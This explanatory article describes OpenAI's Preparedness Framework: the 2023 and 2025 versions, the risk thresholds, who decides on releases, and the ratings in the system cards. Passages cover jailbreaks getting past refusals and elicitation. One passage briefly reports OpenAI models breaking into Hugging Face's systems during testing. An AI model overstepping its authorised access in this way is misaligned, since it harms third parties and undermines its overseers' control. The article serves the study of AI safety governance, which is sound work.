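# OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: How It Has Changed and Who Decides Under It

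## What is OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and how does a decision pass through it?

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for testing whether its AI models could cause mass harm or help someone else cause it, and for deciding what protections it needs before it develops those models further or releases them. OpenAI published the first version in December 2023 and a rewritten one in April 2025. In August 2026, when a model named Astra appeared to be reaching the highest danger level in the policy, OpenAI announced that it would change the framework again. OpenAI wrote the framework itself, and its own staff grade its models under it.

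OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harms, which it defines as those that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Most complaints about chatbots involve much smaller harms, which OpenAI handles under other rules. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI measures dangerous abilities and attaches protections to them in three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research.

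### Why a developer tests for dangerous abilities

A language model develops its abilities during training. Engineers don't program them in directly, so the developer has to find out afterwards what they are. Many of these abilities are both useful and dangerous. A model that can find flaws in software can help the owner patch them or help a criminal break in.

OpenAI uses the term "iterative deployment" for releasing a product in stages, watching what goes wrong and correcting it. In *Statement of Aleksander Mądry* (2023), Mądry, then OpenAI's head of preparedness, told a US Senate forum that this method had driven much of the company's understanding. It works for ordinary faults, which a company can survive and learn from, but is poorly suited to harms such as the release of a pathogen. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI accepts that it may need significant safeguards against harms that have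 never happened. It therefore needs a way to tell when a model has become dangerous before anyone is hurt.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do in one dangerous field. OpenAI's biology evaluations cover the making of a weapon from the first idea to its release, with questions on topics such as laboratory procedures that have gone wrong. They also check whether a model can use relevant tools, for instance to order materials online. These tests are stand-ins, because nobody can responsibly make and release a weapon to see how much a model helps. A poor score can help rule out a danger, but a good score does not establish that the danger is real, as OpenAI concedes in its later *Frontier Governance Framework*.

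The score also depends on elicitation, the effort to draw out everything a model can do. Developers train their public models to refuse dangerous requests, so a test of the public version may measure those refusals rather than what the model knows. OpenAI commits to testing a version that almost never refuses, at its most powerful settings and with the best available scaffolding (software that gives a model tools and lets it work through long tasks). If the company plans to let anyone download the model, testers should also train it further, as an attacker could. People keep finding better elicitation techniques after a release, so OpenAI treats any single result as a lower bound on the model's ability.

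A threshold is the level of capability at which OpenAI's duties change. The 2025 framework sets two for each category, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. A model reaches Critical if it opens an unprecedented route to severe harm, in which case OpenAI needs safeguards during development as well.

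In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what that person could have done with 2021 tools. The 2021 baseline is sensible because it predates ChatGPT, so the spread of other AI tools does not raise the threshold. A model reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or if it can carry out the whole process through connected equipment without human help.

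Safeguards are the measures that stop an ability from causing harm. OpenAI can guard against malicious users by training a model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring conversations, or restricting access to vetted users. If a model might do damage on its own, OpenAI can limit its internet access, require human approval for risky actions, or run it in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Security controls protect the weights, the trained parameters that make up the model, because anyone who stole them could remove the refusals. OpenAI reports its tests and ratings in a system card, which it normally publishes when it releases a model.

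### Where the framework came from

In July 2023, OpenAI and other leading AI developers made voluntary commitments on safety, security and trust. That October, as part of its contribution to the UK AI Safety Summit, OpenAI published *Frontier risk and preparedness*, which announced a new team called Preparedness, led by Mądry. The team would track and forecast catastrophic risks from persuasion, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and models that could copy themselves and adapt without human help. In its submission to the summit, OpenAI said it was forming the team because it expected increasingly severe risks from the misuse of increasingly capable models.

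The team's assignment included a "Risk-Informed Development Policy", which would set out how OpenAI would test its models, what protective actions it could take and who would oversee them. OpenAI published those elements under a different name on 18 December 2023, in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). It presented the framework as one more way of meeting the July commitments. It also credited other organisations that had published Responsible Scaling Policies, a type of policy first proposed by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI described its estimates of the risk levels in this beta version as speculative.

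The framework's timing drew attention to its governance chapter. Weeks earlier, in November 2023, OpenAI's board had removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days. The new policy made the chief executive the default decision-maker and let the board overrule the chief executive's decisions. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the first version, linked these events to the question of whether the right people were making such decisions.

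TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July 2026. OpenAI denies this and says that research leaders for each risk area report to its head of safety.

### The documents and their dates

Four dates matter for what follows.

- 18 December 2023: OpenAI publishes the 2023 framework. It rates each model's risk from low to critical in a table called the scorecard, before and after safety measures.
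- 15 April 2025: OpenAI publishes version 2, the 2025 framework. In the announcement, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company describes Capabilities Reports as the new name for the scorecard and adds a separate report on safeguards.
- 28 May 2026: OpenAI publishes the Frontier Governance Framework, a separate document that it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union.
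- 18 August 2026: OpenAI announces a further rewrite of the Preparedness Framework in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI rewrote the framework in 2025 because it expected future models to be dangerous without safeguards. Until then, the company explained, it had considered its models safe to release because their abilities in the tracked fields were limited. A policy for measuring ability was no longer enough, so OpenAI also had to plan safeguards and show that they worked.

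The Frontier Governance Framework, a legal document, overlaps with the Preparedness Framework but uses different definitions. It counts a risk as systemic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The 2025 Preparedness Framework sets a far higher threshold of thousands of deaths. The Frontier Governance Framework also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. It did not replace the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) called the "foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and it refers readers to the 2025 version for detail on who decides about releases.

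Two events led to the August 2026 announcement. OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. Separately, on 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its model Astra. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was already under way. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rated it the company's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* reported that the company was still working on a framework to codify its new safety practices for training.

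### One model's path to release

Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that is better at laboratory biology than any it has released, and wants to put it into ChatGPT. Under the 2025 framework, the decision would proceed as follows.

The first step is to establish whether the policy applies. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, as well as agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that only its staff will use, if they are a substantial advance on earlier systems. An existing model may be reviewed again after a change such as a major new feature. Minor updates normally don't need review unless the model's abilities jump unexpectedly. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff appointed by OpenAI's leadership, settles doubtful cases, but the imaginary model is not one of them.

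OpenAI then runs its scalable evaluations, automated tests it can repeat for every covered model. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score the company chose in advance as a sign that a model may have reached High or Critical capability. Staff compile the scores in a Capabilities Report, add anything that affects how to interpret them, and send it to the advisory group.

If the model scores above the line on several biology tests, the advisory group can conclude that it has reached High capability, or first ask for a "deep dive". This is a slower and more expensive investigation in which experts try to extract dangerous help from the model, outside evaluators examine it, or researchers run a study in a real laboratory. If every score is below the line, the group can close the matter at once. OpenAI describes the finding as a holistic judgment on all the evidence, so a score above the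 line does not settle the question. OpenAI also says it has treated some models as past a threshold without direct evidence, because it could not rule that out.

The group finds that the model has reached High capability in biology. Work on safeguards should already have started, because OpenAI commits to starting it as soon as a model looks likely to cross a threshold. Staff list the plausible ways this release could lead to severe harm. For example, a novice might use a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the model's refusals, or a user OpenAI has banned might return under a new account. For each route, staff choose a safeguard, a way to measure how well it works, and a standard it must meet. They might measure refusals by how much effort expert attackers need to defeat them, and monitoring by how many harmful exchanges it catches and how fast staff respond.

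The Safeguards Report includes all this, along with an estimate of the remaining risk and any notable gaps in the evidence. Much of the report may carry over from earlier releases, since a monitoring system built for one model can often be used for the next.

The advisory group now has both reports and must judge whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The 2025 framework specifies how big a severe harm is, but not what probability of such a harm would be too high for release. The group also considers what comparable models from other companies already make possible. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or propose stronger safeguards or different conditions of release. OpenAI asks it to keep its demands as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

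The recommendation goes to the chief executive or someone the chief executive has designated. That person makes the decision and can accept the remaining risk, reject the advice, or act without the group's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can call for reports and review leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse them. But the procedure does not require the committee's approval before a release.

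If the answer is yes, OpenAI releases the model and publishes the scope of its tests, the results in each Tracked Category and its reasons for going ahead. For a model with High capability, it also describes the safeguards, though it reserves the right to summarise or redact. If evidence later suggests that the safeguards are not working, the company commits to reviewing them.

If OpenAI had found Critical capability, it would have had to decide whether to continue developing the model before deciding whether to release it. The 2025 framework has no finished list of protections for that level. It requires OpenAI to halt further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

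### A policy that OpenAI applies to itself

OpenAI carries out every required step itself. It sets the thresholds, picks and runs the tests, judges the results and decides whether its protections suffice. There is a practical case for this, since only the developer has the unreleased model and the version that does not refuse requests. But it also means that the company judging the results earns money from the release. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI will bring in outside evaluators if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and if such testing is available and feasible. The advisory group may ask independent experts for an opinion but does not have to. Fortune (2026) describes the framework as an internal policy. Whether an outsider could enforce any of it is a separate legal question.

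On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced a pilot in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* in which four research organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. Their findings could inform a decision under the 2025 framework, but the framework gives them no vote.

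## How did the 2023 scorecard rate risk, and what did it say of OpenAI's 2024 models?

From December 2023 to April 2025, OpenAI's scorecard had four risk levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. None of the models covered here scored above Medium, so the rules that would have blocked a release never applied to them.

### Four categories and four levels

The 2023 framework had four categories:

- Cybersecurity: help with breaking into or disrupting computer systems.
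- CBRN: help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- Persuasion: convincing people to change their beliefs or to act, including through deception and social engineering (tricking someone into giving up information or access).
- Model autonomy: acting without a human in control, which included a model copying itself, acquiring resources and doing AI research.

OpenAI described these as the smallest set of "tripwires" that would catch any catastrophe it could reasonably foresee. It also expected to have missed something, and its sample scorecard had a fifth row for "unknown unknowns".

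Each category had its own definitions of the four levels. For persuasion, they compared a model with human persuaders:

- Low: the model is about as persuasive as a low-quality article.
- Medium: it matches typical human writing, such as an opinion piece from a reputable news source, or a conversation with an ordinary stranger.
- High: it matches a "country-wide change agent", which OpenAI thought could dramatically affect elections.
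- Critical: it can convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest.

OpenAI justified this scale by pointing to cost. Strong persuasion normally takes a lot of human effort, but a model can produce persuasive content up to its own skill level for almost nothing. OpenAI compared a model rated Medium to a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce that a campaign or a scammer could hire.

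At the launch, Mądry told Axios that "we really need to have science" (*OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk*, 2023). The definitions fell some way short of that. For example, it is hard to think of an experiment that would show that a model is as persuasive as a country-wide change agent.

Some early readers thought OpenAI had set the levels too high. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* welcomed the policy but objected to the Critical thresholds in general and to the High threshold for autonomy. *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, also expressed hope for lower thresholds in the final version. In cybersecurity, for example, one definition of Critical required a model to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity, across all software projects, without human help. A model that could do this for most of the world's software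 would not have met that definition, and OpenAI could have kept developing it unless it met the other definition, which covered planning and carrying out novel attacks.

### Two ratings and three rules

OpenAI planned to rate each model twice in each category. The pre-mitigation rating would show how dangerous the model would be if someone stole it or removed its protections. For this rating, testers would use what OpenAI called the "worst known case", a version with no safety measures and with extra training or tailored prompts for the kind of misuse being tested. They would test before, during and after training, including whenever effective computing power had more than doubled. The post-mitigation rating would show how dangerous the model would be as a product, and testers would run the same tests with its safety measures in place.

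Three rules followed from the ratings:

- Release: OpenAI could release a model only if its post-mitigation risk was Medium or below.
- Development: OpenAI could develop a model further only if its post-mitigation risk was High or below. Work to make the model safer could continue.
- Security: once a model's pre-mitigation risk reached High, OpenAI had to have hardened its security against theft, for example by cutting the number of people with access to the weights.

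If OpenAI forecast that a model would reach High or Critical, it also had to have the protections ready by the time the model got there. For Critical models, it also required dependable evidence that the model would not start a Critical-level task unless someone explicitly told it to.

Under the release rule, OpenAI counted restricting access to trusted parties as a possible mitigation, so a model with High pre-mitigation risk could still reach some customers.

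OpenAI worked through an example in which a newly trained model is rated High risk for persuasion. The Preparedness team reports the rating with its evidence, and the chair of the Safety Advisory Group accepts it. OpenAI then can't release the model until mitigations bring the risk down to Medium, and it has to secure the weights against anyone likely to want them, probably foreign disinformation groups. The team proposes mitigations, the advisory group agrees and the company's leadership approves the plan. The board receives the documents and doesn't intervene. The team keeps testing the model with and without the mitigations for the rest of development, and the risk stays at Medium when they are in place and High when they aren't. An outside auditor confirms this, "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found", and OpenAI releases the model.

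In a second example, about development, the team discovers a better prompting technique and projects that a model still in training will reach Critical risk in cybersecurity within six months. OpenAI stops training the model until mitigations can keep the risk at High.

### Why testing the protected model again was a flawed method

In the persuasion example, the outcome depends on the second rating. OpenAI called rerunning capability evaluations on the safeguarded model a "flawed approach" in the change log of its 2025 framework. It did not explain the flaw there, but its results make the flaw fairly clear.

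A model trained to refuse dangerous questions scores zero on them, even if it could answer them. The zero shows only that the model refuses the questions as the tester worded them, and someone with a good jailbreak may still get the answers.

In its system card for GPT-4.5, a large general-purpose model, OpenAI (2025) reported results on long questions about the five stages of making a biological weapon. Without mitigations, the model scored 25% on forming the idea, 28% on acquiring materials, 59% on producing the agent in quantity, 0% on formulating it and 19% on releasing it. With mitigations, it refused to answer and scored 0% on all five. OpenAI also tested the model against jailbreaks on a separate benchmark. Against the most effective tenth of jailbreaks for each prompt, it scored 0.34 out of 1 for safety, compared with 0.87 for OpenAI's reasoning model o1. The 0% scores are therefore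 poor evidence that nobody could extract the biology answers, although the benchmark used different questions and does not show that anyone could.

A model could also score higher with its mitigations than without them. In one task, a model had to find the Ebola genome in an online archive. In its system card for o3-mini, a small reasoning model, OpenAI (2025) reported that o1-preview, an early version of o1, succeeded 100% of the time with its mitigations and 0% without them. Safety training can't plausibly have taught the model to look up viruses, so the gap more likely came from another difference between the two versions or from the test set-up.

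The 2023 framework did tell testers to look for the worst known case in the model with mitigations too, which could have included jailbreaks. OpenAI also did not treat scores of zero caused by refusals as proof of low risk. It rated GPT-4.5 Medium for CBRN after mitigation despite the refusals, and it gave o3-mini the same ratings before and after mitigation "to err on the side of caution". The method would have been much more dangerous for a model rated High before mitigation, because refusals could then have justified releasing it.

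### How the models scored

The table gives the ratings OpenAI published from August 2024 to February 2025, except for the o1 row, which is inferred from later system cards. Deep research, a ChatGPT feature that searched the web and wrote reports, ran on an early version of o3.

| Model | System card | Persuasion | CBRN | Autonomy | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | Medium (borderline) | Low | Low | Low |
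| o1-preview and o1 (inferred) | 2024 | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Deep research | February 2025 | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |

The o1 row is based on four statements by OpenAI. It rated o1 Medium overall. It described o3-mini as its first model to reach Medium in autonomy, and later described deep research as its first to do so in cybersecurity, so the o1 models must have been Low in both. It also said it had introduced heightened monitoring for CBRN and persuasion with the o-series, "given their Medium risk levels". Since GPT-4o was Low for CBRN, the o1 series was very probably the first to reach Medium in that category.

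GPT-4o was the earliest of these models to reach Medium risk for persuasion. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a study of people's opinions on political topics, which compared the model's articles and chatbots with articles by professional writers. The model was no more persuasive overall, but it beat the human writing in three of twelve cases. Under thresholds that OpenAI had registered in advance, this put the text version marginally into Medium.

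GPT-4o's voice version stayed at Low. In a study of more than 3,800 people, its audio clips shifted opinion 78% as much as clips made by humans, and its conversations 65% as much as conversations with a person. A week later, the effects were close to zero. OpenAI gave each model the rating of its highest-risk category, so the three cases out of twelve were enough to make GPT-4o Medium risk overall.

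OpenAI tested o3-mini's persuasiveness using posts from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Human raters scored replies from models and forum users. A reply from GPT-4o, o1 or o3-mini had roughly an 80 to 90% chance of being rated more persuasive than a randomly chosen human reply. That is well above "typical human-written content", the benchmark for Medium, but OpenAI did not consider it High because the models did not outperform top human writers.

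The evidence for GPT-4.5 was weaker, because it came from games in which one model manipulated another. OpenAI found that GPT-4.5 could get GPT-4o to say a secret codeword in 72% of conversations. When playing a con artist, it got a payment 57% of the time, often by asking for only two or three dollars. It is unclear how well these results predict its ability to persuade people.

In the CBRN category (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats), a model was rated Low if it was no more useful than a textbook or a search engine, and Medium if it meaningfully helped experts create a known threat. It was rated High if it meaningfully helped anyone with basic training create a known threat, or if it let an expert develop a new one. OpenAI focused on biology and chemistry, where it thought the barriers to entry were lowest.

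To test GPT-4o, OpenAI randomly assigned experts and novices to answer questions about biological threats with the internet, with GPT-4o, or with a special version that did not refuse. It rated the model Low. When OpenAI later tested o3-mini without safeguards, the model either scored above 20% or at least doubled GPT-4o's pass rate on four of the five stages of making a weapon. Biology experts also rated o3-mini's answers above those of human experts for accuracy, clarity and ease of carrying out in a laboratory.

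The model was much worse at fixing laboratory procedures that had gone wrong. It scored 18% without mitigations and 23% with them, while the median scientist with a PhD scored 42%. OpenAI concluded that o3-mini could help an expert plan the reproduction of a known biological threat but could not replace the hands-on skills that a novice lacks, which placed it at Medium rather than High. A month later, OpenAI reported in its *Deep Research System Card* (2025) that several tests indicated its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, and that it expected them to cross that threshold soon.

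The nuclear part of the rating was much less certain because OpenAI did not use classified information. Ten specialists held 123 conversations with the unprotected o3-mini and rated eight of them High, but later reviewers downgraded all eight.

A model rated Medium for autonomy if it could carry out chains of actions reliably and acquire resources, such as a rented server, or if it could complete well-specified coding tasks on a small or artificial code base. GPT-4o did neither reliably. OpenAI ran 100 trials of tasks related to self-replication and counted no successes. The automatic grader wrongly passed a few attempts. In one, the model set up a web server as instructed but did not run the required language model on it.

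o3-mini reached Medium through coding. OpenAI based this largely on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, of which the model solved 61%. But that figure came from a slightly different version of o3-mini using a new set of internal tools. The launch candidate, with the older tools, solved 39%. The earlier o1 solved 48% with the older tools, and OpenAI had rated it Low. The difference between the two ratings may therefore owe as much to better tools for testing as to a better model.

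Part of the argument that o3-mini was not High is also weak. OpenAI pointed to the model's poor performance on realistic research tasks, including a score of 0% at reproducing code changes made by OpenAI's own staff. But OpenAI suspected that the model scored zero because it followed instructions poorly and confused the format for calling tools. The score is therefore weak evidence that the model couldn't do the work once someone fixed the format.

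GPT-4.5 went back down to Low. OpenAI reported that it solved 38% of the SWE-bench problems, almost the same as o3-mini's launch candidate.

**Cybersecurity.** The main evidence came from capture-the-flag challenges, hacking exercises in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. The table shows the share of challenges each model solved at each difficulty. GPT-4o had 10 attempts at each challenge, and the other models had 12. OpenAI changed the set of challenges over time, so small differences between models mean little.

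| Model | High school | College | Professional | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19% | 0% | 1% | Low |
| o3-mini | 61% | 21% | 21% | Low |
| Deep research, no web access | 82% | 55% | 47% | Medium |
| Deep research, with web access | 92% | 91% | 70% | Medium |
| GPT-4.5 | 53% | 16% | 2% | Low |

Deep research was the first model to reach Medium, even without web access. Its higher scores with web access were misleading because it had often found published solutions. OpenAI removed those attempts and recalculated the single-try success rate. The rate fell from 56.8% to 39% on college-level challenges and from 29.6% to 17.7% on professional ones. After the correction, web access made no clear difference.

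OpenAI did not think deep research posed a significant risk to the public. In a hacking challenge of this kind, the player has one well-defined task and a hint, and knows that a flaw exists, whereas a real attacker has to search for flaws, combine several of them and avoid detection.

The 2023 framework defined Medium by how much a model increased an attacker's productivity, for instance by more than halving the time a key task takes. Challenges that the model attempts alone don't measure that increase. The 2023 sample scorecard had included more direct tests, such as whether security professionals found more bugs with a model's help.

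### What a Medium rating changed

Under the rules, a Medium rating had no effect, because OpenAI could still release the model and hardened security was required only from High upward. OpenAI removed the terms "low" and "medium" in 2025, explaining that they "were not operationally involved in the execution of our Preparedness work".

It had given a different impression that January. In the o3-mini card, OpenAI wrote that it had strengthened its protections in response to the models' growing abilities and "given the Medium post-mitigation risk designations". It listed several measures:

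- filtering dangerous material out of the training data
- training models to reason about safety rules before answering
- a new way of refusing political persuasion tasks
- closer monitoring for CBRN and persuasion
- more spending on security

These two accounts are hard to reconcile completely, but the measures did not follow the ratings closely. o3-mini was rated Low in cybersecurity, yet OpenAI announced new work to track and disrupt hackers who used it. GPT-4.5 was rated Low in autonomy, yet OpenAI listed work on how a model might escape or improve itself. Deep research was rated Medium in both categories, and OpenAI listed much the same measures for it. OpenAI would probably have taken most of these steps whatever the ratings.

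The ratings may have been more useful as an early warning. After deep research reached Medium in cybersecurity, OpenAI planned a larger set of challenges and a simulated network for testing complete attacks. In biology, it increased its investment in safeguards because it expected High capability soon. In both cases OpenAI was preparing for High, the first level at which its rules required anything. By the time it released o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, OpenAI had dropped the lower grades. Its *o3 and o4-mini system card* reported only that neither model had reached High in any of the three new categories.

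## What did the April 2025 revision change in the risk levels and their consequences?

Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI gave each model a risk level that safety measures could lower. Since April 2025, it has rated what a model can do and judged the safety measures separately. A model with High capability in biology now keeps that rating however strong its safety measures are.

Under the older method, mitigation could lower a model's risk rating by removing an ability. In its 2023 sample scorecard, OpenAI imagined a model that could buy extra server space before mitigation but not afterwards, which helped lower its autonomy rating from Medium to Low. In the change log of the 2025 framework, OpenAI instead says that safeguards take many forms and that "reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability". For example, monitoring can stop an attacker without changing what the model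 knows about biology.

The 2025 framework has only two risk levels, High and Critical, which OpenAI's announcement described as thresholds tied to specific commitments. The 2023 version described Critical simply as the "maximal level of concern". In every category, a capability now counts as High if it makes an existing route to severe harm more dangerous, and as Critical if it opens a new one.

The duties that come with High capability vary by category. OpenAI must protect the model's weights against theft in all three categories. In biology and cybersecurity, it also needs safeguards against misuse before release. For cybersecurity, it must also have safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use inside the company, since a misaligned model might do harm without any malicious user. The 2023 release rule did not cover internal use because it defined deployment as releasing a technology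 for external impact.

In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, welcomed the attention to internal use. He thought this was much better than the single sentence on alignment in the 2023 version, but worried that only cybersecurity clearly triggers the duty.

### One dangerous model under both versions

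If a model without protections could guide someone with basic training through making a known pathogen, it would be rated High under both versions of the framework, and OpenAI would have to secure its weights.

Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI would add refusals and monitoring, then rerun the biology tests on the protected model. It could release the model once the second score came down to Medium, and refusals alone might have been enough to lower the score that far.

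Under the 2025 framework, the second score has no role. The model stays High, and the Safety Advisory Group asks whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI lists three claims that could support a yes:

- Users cannot get the dangerous ability out of the model.
- Monitoring will stop them before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale.
- The people with access will not use the model that way.

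At least one of these must hold for every plausible route to harm.

Testing these claims directly gives better evidence than rerunning the biology tests, but the target is less definite. Medium came with a description, whereas "sufficiently minimize" has no number or description. Stein-Perlman called the old approach to misuse "deeply confused" and thought the new paths to preventing it were valid. But he objected that anyone would ask for the risk to be sufficiently minimised at any dangerous level of capability, so the phrase is hardly specific to High. He is right about the wording, because an outsider could not use it to predict which releases OpenAI would refuse.

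The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who had reviewed the first version in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, called the new rules a large retreat from OpenAI's commitments but thought they changed little in practice. The two judgments are compatible. Even in 2023, OpenAI could release a High-risk model after adding protections, but readers of the older text could still hope that OpenAI would find its protections too weak and have to remove the dangerous ability. The 2025 text makes clear that OpenAI plans to release such models with the ability intact.

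### Did the thresholds rise or fall?

OpenAI rewrote both the definitions and the consequences of High and Critical. The table paraphrases the old and new thresholds. A zero-day is a flaw in software that the developers do not yet know about.

| Threshold | 2023 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, High | Helps an expert develop a new threat, or helps someone with basic training create a threat | Helps someone with a basic technical background create a known threat, compared with 2021 tools | Higher for help to experts, clearer for help to novices |
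| Biology, Critical | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, helps anyone at all create a known one, or completes the whole process through connected equipment | Same, without the clause on helping anyone at all | Higher |
| Cybersecurity, High | Finds high-value flaws in hardened targets and shows how to exploit them, or carries out a whole attack from a detailed strategy | Removes a bottleneck to larger-scale attacks, for instance by automating attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets or the exploitation of "operationally relevant" flaws | Lower for exploits, unclear for whole attacks |
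| Cybersecurity, Critical | Exploits zero-days of every severity across all software projects, or devises and carries out novel attacks from a high-level goal | Exploits zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems, or the same novel attacks | Lower for exploits, unchanged for novel attacks |

The revision removed a clause from both the High and Critical thresholds for biology. In 2023, a model that helped an expert make a new but weak threat was High, because OpenAI regarded this as an early sign of catastrophic new threats to come. Such help now counts only if the new threat is highly dangerous, and the model is then Critical. A model that could guide a complete beginner to a known weapon was Critical and is now only High. This change follows from the new meaning of Critical, since giving more people access to a known weapon worsens an existing danger. Still, it moves an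 alarming ability down to a level at which OpenAI can continue development.

Mowshowitz thought the biology thresholds had become stronger and made more sense. The definitions are tidier, and the fixed 2021 baseline is an improvement, but the two missing clauses make the thresholds harder to reach. Stein-Perlman objected that the High definition does not specify whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. A laboratory study could measure the share who succeed, but OpenAI would still have to decide what share is enough.

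The cybersecurity thresholds changed more than Mowshowitz thought; he considered them essentially unchanged. The 2023 version gave an attack on an iPhone that needs no click from its owner as an example of a high-value exploit, and deliberately excluded flaws that could already be bought cheaply. The 2025 wording, "operationally relevant", covers many lesser flaws. At the Critical level, any model that met the old exploit test would also meet the new one, because a model that could exploit all software could also exploit many hardened systems. The change log does not mention this. The 2025 framework still justifies the threshold by the danger of exploits "for all software", a phrase left over from the old version.

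The new wording mattered when OpenAI first rated a model Critical, in *Path to Astra* (2026). The model, Astra, had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. This is reasonable evidence that Astra could attack many hardened systems, but it could not have shown that Astra could break all software. Under the 2023 wording, OpenAI would therefore have needed to rely on the clause about novel attacks.

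Stein-Perlman found the High threshold in cybersecurity vague and worried about the word "automating", because AI might make human hackers much more capable well before it replaces them. The definition partly allows for this, since it lists automation as one of the ways a model might remove a bottleneck. But when OpenAI removed the Medium level, it also removed the only definition based directly on how much a model speeds up human hackers.

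Both reviewers also thought the Critical threshold for cybersecurity was very high, and Mowshowitz worried about how quickly a model might pass from High to Critical. OpenAI first treated a released model as High in February 2026 and designated Astra Critical on 1 September, about seven months later.

### Which releases OpenAI must test, and how

The 2023 framework tied testing to training and to growth in computing power. Reasoning models made this a poor trigger, because developers could add abilities without as much new training. The 2025 framework ties testing mainly to deployment. It covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already addresses the risks. New or updated deployments include new models, new agents, and significant changes in how people can use an existing model, such as letting them train it further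 or download its weights. They also include distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate larger ones) that turn out to be unexpectedly capable.

Stein-Perlman approved of this broad scope. It is broader for releases but narrower for training, because OpenAI now commits to reviewing an unfinished model only if its forecasts and analysis of possible harms suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release.

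OpenAI also came to rely on automated tests, called scalable evaluations, because it was releasing models more often. It wants these tests to produce few false alarms and miss few dangers. The framework does not publish their indicative thresholds, the scores that suggest a model has reached High or Critical. Experts conduct deep dives partly to check that the automated tests measure the right thing.

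The advisory group can set aside a score above the threshold, for instance because the test's method was weak. Some such judgment is unavoidable, since a flawed test should not decide whether a model is released, but it means no one has to follow a threshold set in advance.

Stein-Perlman pointed out that OpenAI treats test results as a lower bound on a model's ability, but needs an upper bound to show that the model is below High. He suggested a safety buffer to allow for what better elicitation might add. If the indicative threshold were 50%, for example, a ten-point buffer would mean that OpenAI treated a model scoring 45% as having crossed it. The 2025 framework sets no such buffer, though it says that OpenAI takes the uncertainty into account.

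### The first models under the new version

The first models OpenAI released under the 2025 framework were the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which it rated below High in every Tracked Category. They came closest to High in biology. OpenAI tested versions of the models trained not to refuse, and both scored above 20% on each of the five stages of making a biological weapon. On questions about hands-on knowledge that rarely appears in print, both models beat the 80th-percentile PhD expert's score of 63%, but neither beat the experts' consensus score of 80%. On 108 questions about faulty laboratory procedures, only a version of o3 with web access and no refusals beat the median expert's score of 42%.

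OpenAI repeated its conclusion from earlier that year that its models could help experts but were only close to meaningfully helping novices. It compared the results with human scores but did not explain what result would have led it to rate the models High. The models were close enough to the High threshold that a safety buffer could have changed their rating.

The cybersecurity evidence was stronger than in earlier system cards because OpenAI added a test of complete attacks. In one scenario, the model started with access to a single computer in a simulated online shop. It had to find a password, take over the web server and steal data from cloud storage, without knowing where the weaknesses were. Neither model succeeded alone or with a rough plan, but both could when testers supplied part of the code. Pattern Labs, a security firm that tested the models independently, found that o3 solved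 16 of 19 easy challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. It concluded that o3 would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

In tests of AI self-improvement, o3 reproduced 44% of a set of code changes made by OpenAI's staff, while o3-mini had scored 0%. The jump makes it more plausible that confusion over the tool format, rather than a lack of ability, had held o3-mini back. On a harder test, which involved rebuilding published AI research from scratch, o3 scored 18% and o4-mini 24%. OpenAI judged both models too weak at open-ended work to be rated High.

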